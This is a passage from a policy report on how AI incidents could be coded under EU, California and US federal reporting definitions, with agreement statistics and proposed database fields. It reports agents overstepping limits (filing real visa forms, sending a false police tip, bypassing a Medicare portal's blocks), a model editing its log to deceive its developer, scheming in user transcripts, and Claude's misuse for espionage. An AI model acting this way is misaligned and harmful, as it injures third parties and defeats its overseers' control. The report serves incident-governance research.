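California requires neither event to be reported, because nobody was hurt. The tip could have led to an injury more easily than the forms. If officers had acted on it and injured somebody during an arrest, Anthropic would have had to consider the loss-of-control clause. It would still have been unclear whether sending a single message amounts to a loss of control, and whether the injury resulted from the message or from the officers' own decisions. The question of causation would be easier to answer under the EU's definition, which includes indirect causes.

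Both events look like control incidents, as Hoefer says of the visa forms. Anthropic had limited the model to a practice copy of the form, so filing the real one went beyond its task. Anthropic could argue that 20 applications nobody processed were not significant. That argument is weaker for the false homicide tip, because such a tip can divert police from real cases and put an innocent person under suspicion. Published accounts describe the model's task in less detail for the tip than for the forms, so a coder has less evidence about which limits the model crossed.

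The databases would probably list the two events separately because each had its own victim and date, even though Anthropic disclosed them together. In the AIID, the harmed party would be the police department for the tip and, if editors accepted wasted official time as a harm or near harm, the State Department for the forms.

The MIT subdomain for the tip would be "false or misleading information". The forms would fall under "lack of capability or robustness", assuming the model confused a real form with a practice one. If it knew the form was real, the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals would fit better. How to classify intention also depends on whether the model knew, which is unknown. TechRadar reports that in some other Anthropic tests, the company told models they were in an offline simulation although the machines were connected to the internet. A model in that position might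 not expect its actions to affect anybody.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for a few important decisions in each attack.

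The federal guidance would treat the campaign as a cybersecurity incident. It is not a control incident, because the attackers directed Claude, however autonomously it acted.

The campaign would not be a critical safety incident in California either. It caused no known injury, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control clauses, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic to subvert its controls. The remaining clause requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. A cyberattack counts only if the model lacked meaningful human oversight, and here the attackers made the important decisions. Even if a court thought their oversight was insufficient, the damage would have to exceed $1 billion.

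The EU would probably require a report, because Claude's involvement led to serious cybersecurity breaches, for which the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline. The Code covers misuse by outsiders as well as misbehaviour by the model itself. A provider that had not signed the Code could argue that copying information is not one of the Act's four outcomes, unless the theft also infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

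At the time, SB 53 had not taken effect, and the EU's duties applied only to models that had reached the market since 2 August 2025. Whether Anthropic had a duty therefore depends on which version of Claude the attackers used.

The AIID would list Anthropic as the alleged developer and the attackers as the alleged deployer, which would show that outsiders used the model. CSET's field for intended harm would be positive, unlike in the other four cases. The OECD relationship would be "overreliance and intentional misuse", and the MIT subdomain would be the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

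The MIT field for the responsible entity is harder to fill in. The author would choose "human" because people picked the targets and wanted the intrusions. A coder who gave more weight to Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work might choose "AI". In a statistical summary, the campaign would then count as caused by an AI, like the Hugging Face incident.

### A death attributed to a chatbot

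Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Other families have made similar claims. On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco Superior Court grouped several suits against OpenAI for joint handling (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by the successor of a woman who died, claims defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death.

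Raine is the only one of the five cases with a death, which is one of the outcomes in the EU definition. It is uncertain whether the model led to the death, directly or indirectly. Under the Code, a company must report if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood, and the deadline would be ten days after it learned of the model's involvement, long before any trial. A coder should therefore leave this element unknown while the parties dispute the facts, and should not mark it false just because no court has ruled.

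A second doubt is whether there was an "incident or malfunctioning" at all. If a chatbot tends to agree with a distressed user because its developer trained it to be agreeable, the developer could argue that it worked as planned. In a claim of defective design, the plaintiff accepts that the product worked as designed but argues that the design was dangerous, so a court could hold the developer liable without finding a malfunction in the Commission's sense. The developer's argument seems weak, since no developer plans for its chatbot to encourage suicide, but the Commission's wording allows it.

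In California, a death would satisfy the injury condition of the loss-of-control clause, but the family would still have to show that somebody lost control of the model. A private conversation with a chatbot might just qualify under the Assembly committee's broad description of loss of control. But then almost any injury linked to a chatbot would qualify, and legislators could have achieved that more simply by requiring companies to report all injuries. A narrower reading, which would exclude the conversation, is more plausible here than for Brightwater's agent, which had broken a specific rule about pharmacists. It is also uncertain whether the model was above the computation threshold, because OpenAI has not published the figure.

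The federal guidance would not apply. It concerns agents that take actions, and the allegations concern what a chatbot wrote to its user.

The AIID requires only an alleged harm, so its editors could record the death while the lawsuit continues. The author would code the MIT fields as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, with the subdomain overreliance and unsafe use. CSET's count of deaths would be 1, but its field for a clear link between the AI and the outcome would be "maybe". In the OECD framework, the severity would be "serious incident" and the relationship would be "contributing factor". A coder who accepted OpenAI's account would reject that relationship, so the source of the claim belongs in the description.

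### The cases compared

The first table gives the legal results, with the deciding element in each cell.

| Event | EU serious incident, with the Code | California critical safety incident | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably: serious cybersecurity breach | No, according to Cal OES: no injury; deception clause arguable | Yes: uninstructed attack on another company |
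| GitHub post | No: none of the outcomes | No: no injury | Probably, if the post was significant |
| Visa forms | No: none of the outcomes | No: no injury | Probably, if the filings were significant |
| False police tip | No: none of the outcomes | No: no injury | Probably: significant action, limits less clear |
| Espionage with Claude | Probably: serious cybersecurity breach | No: no injury, damage below $1 billion | No: attackers directed the model |
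| Death in *Raine* | Unknown: causation disputed | Probably not: no loss of control in the ordinary sense | No: no action by an agent |

The second gives the author's coding for the databases.

| Event | AIID entry | MIT entity and intention | MIT subdomain | OECD relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | AI, intentional | AI pursuing its own goals | Direct cause |
| GitHub post | Doubtful | AI, intentional | AI pursuing its own goals | Direct cause |
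| Visa forms | Possible | AI, unclear | Lack of capability or robustness | Direct cause |
| False police tip | Probable | AI, unclear | False or misleading information | Direct cause |
| Espionage with Claude | Yes | Human, intentional | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Death in *Raine* | Yes | AI, unintentional | Overreliance and unsafe use | Contributing factor |

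The Hugging Face breach and the espionage campaign are similar under the EU rules. In both, a model helped to break into other organisations' systems, and the Code sets the same deadline. The databases record who wanted the intrusion, so they give the two incidents different values for entity, subdomain and relationship. A researcher who searched only the cyberattack subdomain for reportable events would find the espionage campaign and miss the Hugging Face breach.

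The GitHub post and the police tip are also alike in law, since both are probably control incidents and neither is reportable in the EU or California. But they share no MIT subdomain, and the GitHub post may have no AIID entry. A search for control incidents by subject would therefore need to cover misinformation as well as AI safety.

The reverse happens with the Hugging Face breach and the GitHub post. They have the same database values in the table except for the AIID entry, but the EU would probably require a report only of the breach. The relevant difference is what happened to third parties, and the AIID's field for harmed parties is the best place to find it.

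Hugging Face and *Raine* have little in common in the databases, but California probably excludes both. The Hugging Face incident was a loss of control that injured no one, while *Raine* involves a death but not a loss of control in the ordinary sense. An event with both a loss of control and a death would probably have been reported to Cal OES. A database that stored only "not reportable" for each incident would not show how close each came to being reportable.

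## Can coders who see only public evidence agree on the legal categories?

No published study appears to have measured how often coders agree that an event is a serious incident or a critical safety incident. Studies of similar coding tasks suggest that people would agree fairly well on the type of harm and less well on causes, risks and breaches of rules.

Coders also lack much of the evidence, because it never becomes public. When evidence is missing, two careful coders can agree perfectly that an element is unknown, and more training will not help them determine it. Clearer definitions may help when coders have the evidence and still disagree.

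### Where public evidence comes from

Authorities in the EU and California keep companies' incident reports confidential, so coders depend on voluntary disclosures, victims, journalists, and documents that courts or parliaments release. Cal OES's portal also keeps reports from the public confidential, so what victims report there doesn't add to the public record.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters between an event and a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the events reaching each filter passed it, only about a quarter would pass all six.

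Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to the TechRadar opinion piece by Mitiga's chief operating officer. He counts over 80 himself but doesn't list them, so readers can't check the difference. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Probably nobody outside the company could have noticed the other half.

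Transcripts that users post online are another source. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming (roughly, an AI system covertly pursuing a goal its operators don't want) between October 2025 and March 2026. Such transcripts could help a coder judge whether an agent ignored its instructions. They are less useful for judging whether it deceived its developer, and they don't cover models that only a company's own staff use.

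### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. The agent got around the portal's repeated blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government's systems missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why.

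Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
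| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public |
| 23 November | The minister releases almost 100 pages of documents |

The widely quoted 84-day delay runs from 18 June, US time, to the email of 10 September. OpenAI knew for about the last month of that period. The company attributed that month to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

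That explanation affects when a legal deadline would start. If the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied and OpenAI became aware on 12 August, its report would have been due on 17 August. If it became aware only after validating the facts, the deadline could have been weeks later. Even with every date in the table, an outsider can't tell which reading is right without knowing what the security team believed in August.

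The answers to factual questions also changed as more evidence came out:

| Question | Late September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read non-public files? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it write to the server? | The agency said so, but the claim was under investigation | Yes: by OpenAI's account, a small test file |
| How did it get in? | Not public | It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface |
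| Did it read patient records? | OpenAI found no evidence of it | No change |

The September answers on writing and access come from Tom's Hardware and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). A coder working in August would have had no incident to code. Two coders may therefore have given different answers on how the agent got in only because they worked in different months.

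The breach was probably a control incident under the legal definitions. The blocks belonged to the Australian agency, not to OpenAI, but the US federal definition includes an operator's implicit policies, and a research task doesn't normally permit breaking into a website. The breach wasn't a critical safety incident under the injury clauses because nobody was hurt.

Evidence can also be lost when disclosure is delayed. The TechRadar opinion piece notes that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its records of the first intrusion. Google took four months to confirm Gemini's May breach, and by then the three affected companies may no longer have had such records.

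Voluntary disclosure may be slowest for the events that matter most under the law. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare case was not among them, probably because cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track". Most of the legal definitions also depend on harm to a third party. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of Slow Track cases as soon as possible.

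### What an outsider could establish

The table shows who outside the company could supply evidence for each legal element, and what a coder could usually conclude from it.

| Legal element | Outside source | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Families, doctors, coroners, court papers | Settled, often early |
| Serious disruption of infrastructure | Operators and their customers | Settled early, but "irreversible" may take months |
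| Breach of another organisation's system | The victim, if it notices | Settled late |
| Infringement of rights obligations | Regulators and courts | Unknown until a ruling |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Officials, insurers, company accounts | Usually clear that the event fell short |
| The AI's part in causing the harm | Victims' chat logs, expert witnesses | Often disputed |
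| Uninstructed action or loss of control | Users' transcripts, sometimes | Unknown unless the company explains the task |
| Copied weights | The thief, a buyer, the police | Usually unknown |
| Deception of the developer | Whistleblowers | Usually unknown |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | None with the developer's data | Unknown |
| Training computation above 10^26 operations | Independent estimates | Clear only for models far from the threshold |
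| Date the company learned of the event | Parliaments, courts, sometimes the victim | Unknown, or known months later |

Outsiders can therefore show that an event falls outside the state definitions more easily than they can show that it meets them. If nobody was hurt, a coder can mark the weights and loss-of-control clauses false without knowing anything about the model. The coder can't settle the deception clause, because only people who work for the developer could do that. The EU definition is easier to apply from outside, since it depends mostly on outcomes that victims can see. The federal definition is the hardest to apply, because it doesn't require a victim and depends on what an operator allowed.

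Public reports can omit even basic facts. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In 112 of them (8.4 per cent), the reporting didn't support any category of harm to an individual child.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each is a serious incident.

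| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder says yes** | 4 | 3 |
| **First coder says no** | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94 incidents, so their raw agreement is 94 per cent. This flatters them, because most incidents are obvious negatives. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each coder says yes to 7 per cent of incidents and no to 93 per cent. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5 per cent of the time, and both would say no 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 87 per cent, and

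kappa = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Both coders would also report seven serious incidents, but only four events would be on both lists, so matching totals don't show that coders agree.

Kappa depends on how common the category is. If the coders had both said yes to 47 incidents and both said no to 47, with the same six disagreements, raw agreement would still be 94 per cent but kappa would be 0.88. Reportable events are rare, so even careful coders are likely to get a modest kappa, and it is best to publish the full table of answers beside it.

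Small samples make kappa imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the example runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. It reports a kappa of 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, and calls the interval the part that matters most. Because the interval includes zero, the agreement could be due to chance.

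### How well people agree about incidents

Jiao and colleagues had two people code each incident independently and compared their answers on 150 incidents chosen at random. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, three people judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and four did the same for a question about chatbots and self-harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tests a taxonomy of AI security incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) concerns the actions people took to repair harm in AIAAIC's incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted faults in a working AI service by root cause.

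| Source | Incidents compared | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | How the system failed | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Whether a worst case was plausible | Kappa 0.58 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* | Small samples | Match with the vehicle question | Mean kappa 0.56 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* | Small samples | Match with the chatbot question | Mean kappa 0.68 |
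| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 | Tags for a security incident | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | 200 | Repair actions; people involved | 93%; 90% |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | Root cause | Kappa 0.89 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance. The Jaccard index divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used, so the figures are not directly comparable. The percentages for *What Comes After Harm?* may be higher than chance-corrected scores would be.

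By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failures as provisional. They found the least agreement where categories have contested boundaries. For example, deciding whether a system breached the norms of its setting or failed to comply with governance rules is similar to the judgement that the EU's rights clause requires. The worst-case flag, which had the lowest score of the three, covers incidents whose reports can't confirm whether harm fully occurred. Judging a near miss or an increase in risk involves a similar guess.

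On the chatbot question, people agreed well on whether a system had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (0.87). They agreed less on whether the event involved a conversation between a US user and a conversational AI system (0.51). Legal definitions have similar scope conditions, such as whether a model is a frontier model, and coders may find those harder to judge than the harm.

The engineers' result is the best in the table, probably because they had only four categories and access to the service's own records. They had also refined their rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents before coding the rest. Their sample doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

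### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of incidents cheaply, and several projects already use them for this. The largest test of agreement is in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal article about who can halt a harmful AI system. Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code 1,400 incidents from the AIID.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
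| Was the AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could anybody have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here. That is a fair defence of the second result but a weak one for the third, because the most common answer to the third question, that a stop was possible but absent, covers only about half of the incidents in the final data. The third question is also the closest of the three to a legal judgement, since it asked coders whether the missing element was a technology or a legal power.

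Disagreement affected the rarer category most. Perez reports that nothing stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, or 86 per cent if he resolved the contested cases the other way. That change would cut the number of systems that somebody stopped from 241 to about 170. A count of reportable incidents would be just as sensitive to disagreement, because they are also a small minority.

Two models can also agree on a wrong code. Perez checked 24 codes on which the models agreed and corrected five. He chose the 24 deliberately, not at random, so the result isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

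Comparisons between models and people give mixed results:

- In *What Comes After Harm?*, GPT-4 Turbo matched the human coding of repair actions in 87 per cent of cases and of the people involved in 79 per cent. The project then used it on the rest of 1,060 incidents.
- In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was about 0.55, against 0.71 among the people.
- In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a small Claude model agreed with people on the overall match at least as well as they agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.56 for vehicles, 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots). But it did much worse on whether the vehicle incident involved the relevant event (0.51 against 0.80). Its authors tested one model once and warn that the samples are too small to show that it is as good as a person.

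The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident view* describes its classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts. That is a low standard for severity, because the human reviewers in the MIT AI Risk Initiative pilot often disagreed about it. The pilot covered all seven MIT domains with only ten incidents, so each domain had very few.

Language models also raise problems that human coders mostly don't. A model may remember an incident from its training data and so use evidence that the other coders never saw. Two models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement look more independent than it is. The coders may also have, or appear to have, an interest in the result, since Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models in all the real cases in the previous section.

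### Evidence on legal categories

The closest evidence on legal categories comes from the AI Act's risk classes, which apply to systems rather than incidents. Using the drafts then under negotiation, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified more than 100 AI systems that companies use. It put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent in the low-risk class, and left 40 per cent unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

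appliedAI Institute for Europe's newer *Risky Business Safe Bets* covers the highest-risk product of each of 628 German AI startups, and its team could not conclusively classify 69 of those products, or 11 per cent. The drop from the older exercise's 40 per cent doesn't necessarily show that the final Act is clearer, because the two exercises covered different kinds of companies and the newer one also used a language model. The institute's *Risk Classification Database* reports that some systems in the older sample were unclear simply because the team lacked details about them. Neither percentage measures agreement between coders, since each is the share of systems that one team could not classify.

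In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large company an online tool that led them through the Act's classification rules. They had the most trouble interpreting legal definitions and working out the Act's scope, and explanations and examples helped. In the first phase, 11 people each classified a system from their own work, so that phase couldn't show whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

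Agreement is imperfect even when no facts are missing. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three classes and reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.69. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least on requirements where recognising an AI-specific risk took specialist judgement.

Language models seem able to identify the more clearly defined classes. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 0.85 for identifying high-risk systems in generated scenarios, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The system had difficulty separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act defines less explicitly. Test scenarios normally include the facts needed for legal classification, but news reports often omit them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker nevertheless uses such reports to put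 35 per cent of incidents in the high-risk class and 3 per cent in the unacceptable one. Those percentages are rough estimates at best, given how many systems the appliedAI team could not classify with better information.

Coders may even disagree about whether an event is an AI incident at all. AIAAC has entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and on industrial waste from a Microsoft one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* does not count either as an AI incident because no AI application caused the harm. A lawyer applying the EU definition would probably agree, since neither event was an incident or malfunction of an AI system.

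### The study that would answer the question

A study of agreement on legal incident categories would have to measure missing evidence and disagreement separately. One design would work as follows:

1. Researchers choose events that include many likely serious incidents, critical safety incidents and control incidents, along with events that clearly fail each definition.
2. They prepare a file of public sources for each event, with a fixed cut-off date, so that every coder sees the same evidence.
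3. At least two lawyers and two trained coders without legal training work independently. They mark each legal element true, false or unknown before they judge the event as a whole.
4. The coders then repeat the exercise with evidence that emerged later, such as the documents from the Australian parliament or exhibits from California's suit against OpenAI.
5. Several language models code the same files more than once, including some events that became public after their training ended.

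Researchers would compare coders within a round to see how much they disagree about the same evidence, and compare rounds to see how much the missing evidence mattered. They would also need to report how often coders chose "unknown", because coders who marked everything unknown would agree perfectly without classifying any incidents.

The number of events researchers need to code depends on which events they choose. If 7 per cent of events qualified and coders agreed on 94 per cent, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 1,300 events to estimate kappa to within 0.1. If half of the events qualified, about 250 would be enough, even if coders agreed on only 80 per cent. But because kappa depends on how common a category is, kappa from the smaller sample wouldn't apply directly to a whole database. Researchers should therefore also publish how often coders agreed on positive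 and on negative cases.

Agreement among coders still wouldn't show that they apply the law as an authority does. Officials who have read the confidential reports could code the same public files, then check their answers against their own records. If they published only the share of answers that changed, researchers would learn how often public evidence leads to the wrong answer without seeing any company's report.

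## Which new fields and coding rules would fill the gaps?

A public database can record how an incident stands under the law in one of three ways:

- It can store one label per law, such as "critical safety incident: yes".
- It can store the legal elements in separate fields and compute the labels from them.
- It can use the same reporting form as the authorities.

Separate fields seem the best choice for now, mainly because the laws differ and keep changing. Drug regulators and companies already handle a similar problem this way.

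The OECD's common form and the drug-reporting format are published schemes. The comparison of the three designs, the new fields and their rules, and the worked example are this report's own proposals, and nobody has tested them.

### One label per law

Labels take little work to add. A coder reads about the incident and answers one question for each law, and researchers can count the answers straight away. Labels work best where an authority has already decided whether the incident meets the law's definition, because the coder only has to copy the decision. For example, Cal OES said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, so a coder can accurately record "no" for that law.

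However, a "no" label doesn't show which element of the definition an incident failed to meet. If two coders choose different labels, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the injury or about the meaning of "loss of control". Labels also become outdated when a law changes. If California removed the injury condition from its loss-of-control clause, somebody would have to reread every incident labelled "no" to find the ones in which a developer lost control and nobody was hurt.

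A database may also need several labels for one statute. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident once for reporting and again for whistleblowers, so a single yes-or-no label cannot cover both definitions.

### Separate fields for the legal elements

In this design, coders record facts and a fixed rule turns them into labels. The rule for SB 53's weights clause would require a frontier model, unauthorised access to its weights, and a resulting death or injury.

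The fields should be at least as detailed as the most detailed law. California counts any bodily injury and the EU counts only serious harm to health, so a database should store how many people were injured and how many went to hospital. A separate coding rule for each law can then apply that law's threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the level of risk materialisation, roughly how far a danger has turned into harm, among the choices that designers of any reporting system have to make. If a database stores outcomes separately, its users can make that choice themselves.

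The main drawback of these additions is that coders must answer more questions about each incident. Some elements of the legal definitions also can't be reduced to facts. For example, whether somebody infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights is a legal conclusion, so the database can only record who has reached that conclusion.

**The precedent in drug safety.** The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) publishes a format called E2B, which companies and regulators use to exchange reports of bad reactions to drugs. Suppose somebody reports the bleeding of Brightwater's customer in this format. The report would hold three separate kinds of information:

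1. **The reaction.** The sender chooses the closest code for internal bleeding from MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms.
2. **The criteria that make a case legally "serious".** These are death, danger to life, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, and any other medically important condition. Each has its own field, and the sender would mark the hospital stay.
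3. **The local duty.** A field numbered C.1.7 asks whether the case meets the local criteria for an expedited report, meaning one that the regulator must receive quickly.

A customer who bled briefly and went home would have the same reaction code, but the hospital criterion would not apply. The ICH (2013) guide assumes that the person who reported the reaction also says whether it was serious. If they don't, the sender decides.

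Regulators can attach their own deadlines to the local field. Japan's regulator, PMDA, has seven-day and 15-day reports. Both are coded "yes" in C.1.7, and a separate category records the deadline. For a case that nobody had to report, PMDA requires the answer "false".

Four features of the format would suit AI incidents.

- **Facts and legal judgements follow different rules.** A company or regulator that passes on a case may not change the medical information unless it has learned something new, according to ICH. It may update the seriousness criteria, the answer to C.1.7 and its own view of whether the drug caused the reaction.
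- **Each reaction has its own criteria.** The previous version of the format marked the whole case as serious, as ICH (2026) explains in its training slides. If a patient had a rash and fatal liver failure, the mark did not show which reaction was serious. An AI incident entry that covers a long campaign has the same problem.
- **A blank can carry a reason.** The codes distinguish a value that nobody knows, one that nobody asked about, and one that the sender is withholding.
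- **Only one version of the dictionary applies within a report.** Coders of AI incidents could likewise use one version of each law for each judgement.

Computed labels can still be wrong when the facts are right. Software documented in Oracle's *PMDA E2B Report Mapping for SERIOUSNESS [A.1.5.2]* used to fill in the death criterion from the patient's death details, even if the death was unrelated to any reaction in the report. Oracle changed the rule so that the answer is "yes" only if at least one included reaction is associated with a death. A database of AI incidents would likewise need to link each harm to the event that caused it.

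Other parts of the format would not transfer well. ICH tells senders to leave all the seriousness fields blank if a reaction is not serious, but a reader of a public database would probably take a blank to mean that nobody had checked. A valid drug report also needs an identifiable patient, and a theft of model weights or a near miss may have no victim. Most importantly, ICH's members share one list of seriousness criteria, while lawmakers have not agreed on one for AI.

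### A form shared with authorities

The OECD intends its 29 fields to support both mandatory and voluntary reports. At best, a hospital, a developer and an authority would all describe an event in the same terms, and a database could import any public report without recoding it. Similarly, Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, describe what a mandatory reporting regime should collect and suggest that the same content should inform voluntary and citizen reports.

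Perset and colleagues designed the OECD form to complement national rules, so it doesn't include each country's legal criteria. They also acknowledge that officials may want further details, such as causes, from people with privileged access. Tessel knows its agent's instructions, but a hospital doesn't. A single form would either ask the hospital questions it can't answer or leave out facts that an authority needs from Tessel.

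The drug format shows that a shared form is possible but doesn't remove differences between laws. ICH developed the format by consensus, though it left some requirements out of the common guide because regional laws differ. ICH expects each region to publish its own guide.

Changing a shared form is also slow. ICH published the current version in 2013. In slides from January 2026, it still tells global companies to prepare to exchange reports in both that version and the old one, and warns that converting between them affects data quality.

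Database editors can add fields for legal elements now, and governments could later include the useful ones in a common form. Editors can't adopt such a form by themselves, and even if governments agreed on one, the reports would stay confidential under present laws.

### Six fields and their rules

The table lists six proposed fields for information that existing schemes record poorly or omit. Every field also accepts "unknown", "withheld" and "not examined".

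| Field | Permitted values | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Training; test designed to elicit deception; other test; internal use; deployed; storage | Choose the model's situation when the event began, even if the event later spread. Employees doing ordinary work with their company's own model count as internal use, even if the model is also on sale. |
| Instruction | Instructed; directed by an attacker; uninstructed; no action by a model | Compare the decisive action with the task and limits that the operator set. A badly written instruction still counts as an instruction. If the task is not public, choose "unknown". |
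| Control | Kept; bypassed; lost and regained; lost | Choose "bypassed" if the system broke a limit but the people responsible could still have switched it off. Choose one of the "lost" values only if they could not. Note whether the developer or the user lost control. |
| Target of deception | None; developer; deployer or user; outsider | Choose a target if the model hid or falsified something that the target relied on, whether or not the attempt worked. An open refusal is not deception. More than one target may apply. |
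| Model weights | Not affected; accessed; modified; copied out | Count only unauthorised acts, and only the weights themselves. Leaked customer data or source code does not count. If nothing shows that the weights left the company, choose "accessed" or "modified". |
| Evidence of increased risk | None; developer's statement; outside assessment; before-and-after comparison | Record the strongest evidence in the sources, never the coder's own estimate. Choose the comparison only if a source assesses the risk both before and after the event. |

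Several values come from existing laws. SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use, excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and lists model storage in its definition of catastrophic risk. The distinction between an attacker's directions and uninstructed action comes from the federal guidance. The values for control and for evidence of increased risk have no direct legal source.

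The value "bypassed" records what happened without settling whether Brightwater lost control of its agent, so a researcher can compute the label under either reading of SB 53. If a court later chooses one reading, researchers can apply it without returning to the newspaper article.

The deception field also separates two cases that the existing schemes code identically. The target is "developer" for the Tessel model that edited its log and "none" for a model that openly refused to close a forbidden file.

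Two remaining gaps each need a new field. The first would hold the estimated number of operations used to train the model and any known EU designation as a model with systemic risk. A number is better than a yes or no on whether the model exceeds the legal threshold, because legislators may change the threshold. The second would record whether operators restored a disrupted service, could restore it, or had lost it permanently.

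Coders will often have to choose "unknown" for instruction and deception. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can't always recover the missing evidence by repeating the event. GovAI recommends that reporting rules specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. But MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a tension between keeping prompts and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

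### Who says that the law applies?

The six fields describe the event. A separate legal-status record should show who has said that a law applies, and on what basis. Each statement gets its own line, with one of four bases:

- **Report filed.** The company or the authority has confirmed that the company filed a report. This doesn't establish that the event met the definition.
- **Claim by others.** A victim, journalist, plaintiff or politician says that the event qualifies.
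- **Coder's judgement.** The coder has applied the rule for that law to the fields.
- **Authority's finding.** A court, or the body that receives reports or enforces the law, has publicly said whether the event qualifies.

Here is how three lines might look for the Hugging Face breach.

| Law and version | Basis | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reporting definition, 2025 text | Authority's finding | Cal OES, August 2026 | Does not qualify |
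| EU rules, provision unknown | Report filed | OpenAI's notification, according to GovAI | Notified, no finding recorded |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Coder's judgement | The author, December 2026 | Control incident |

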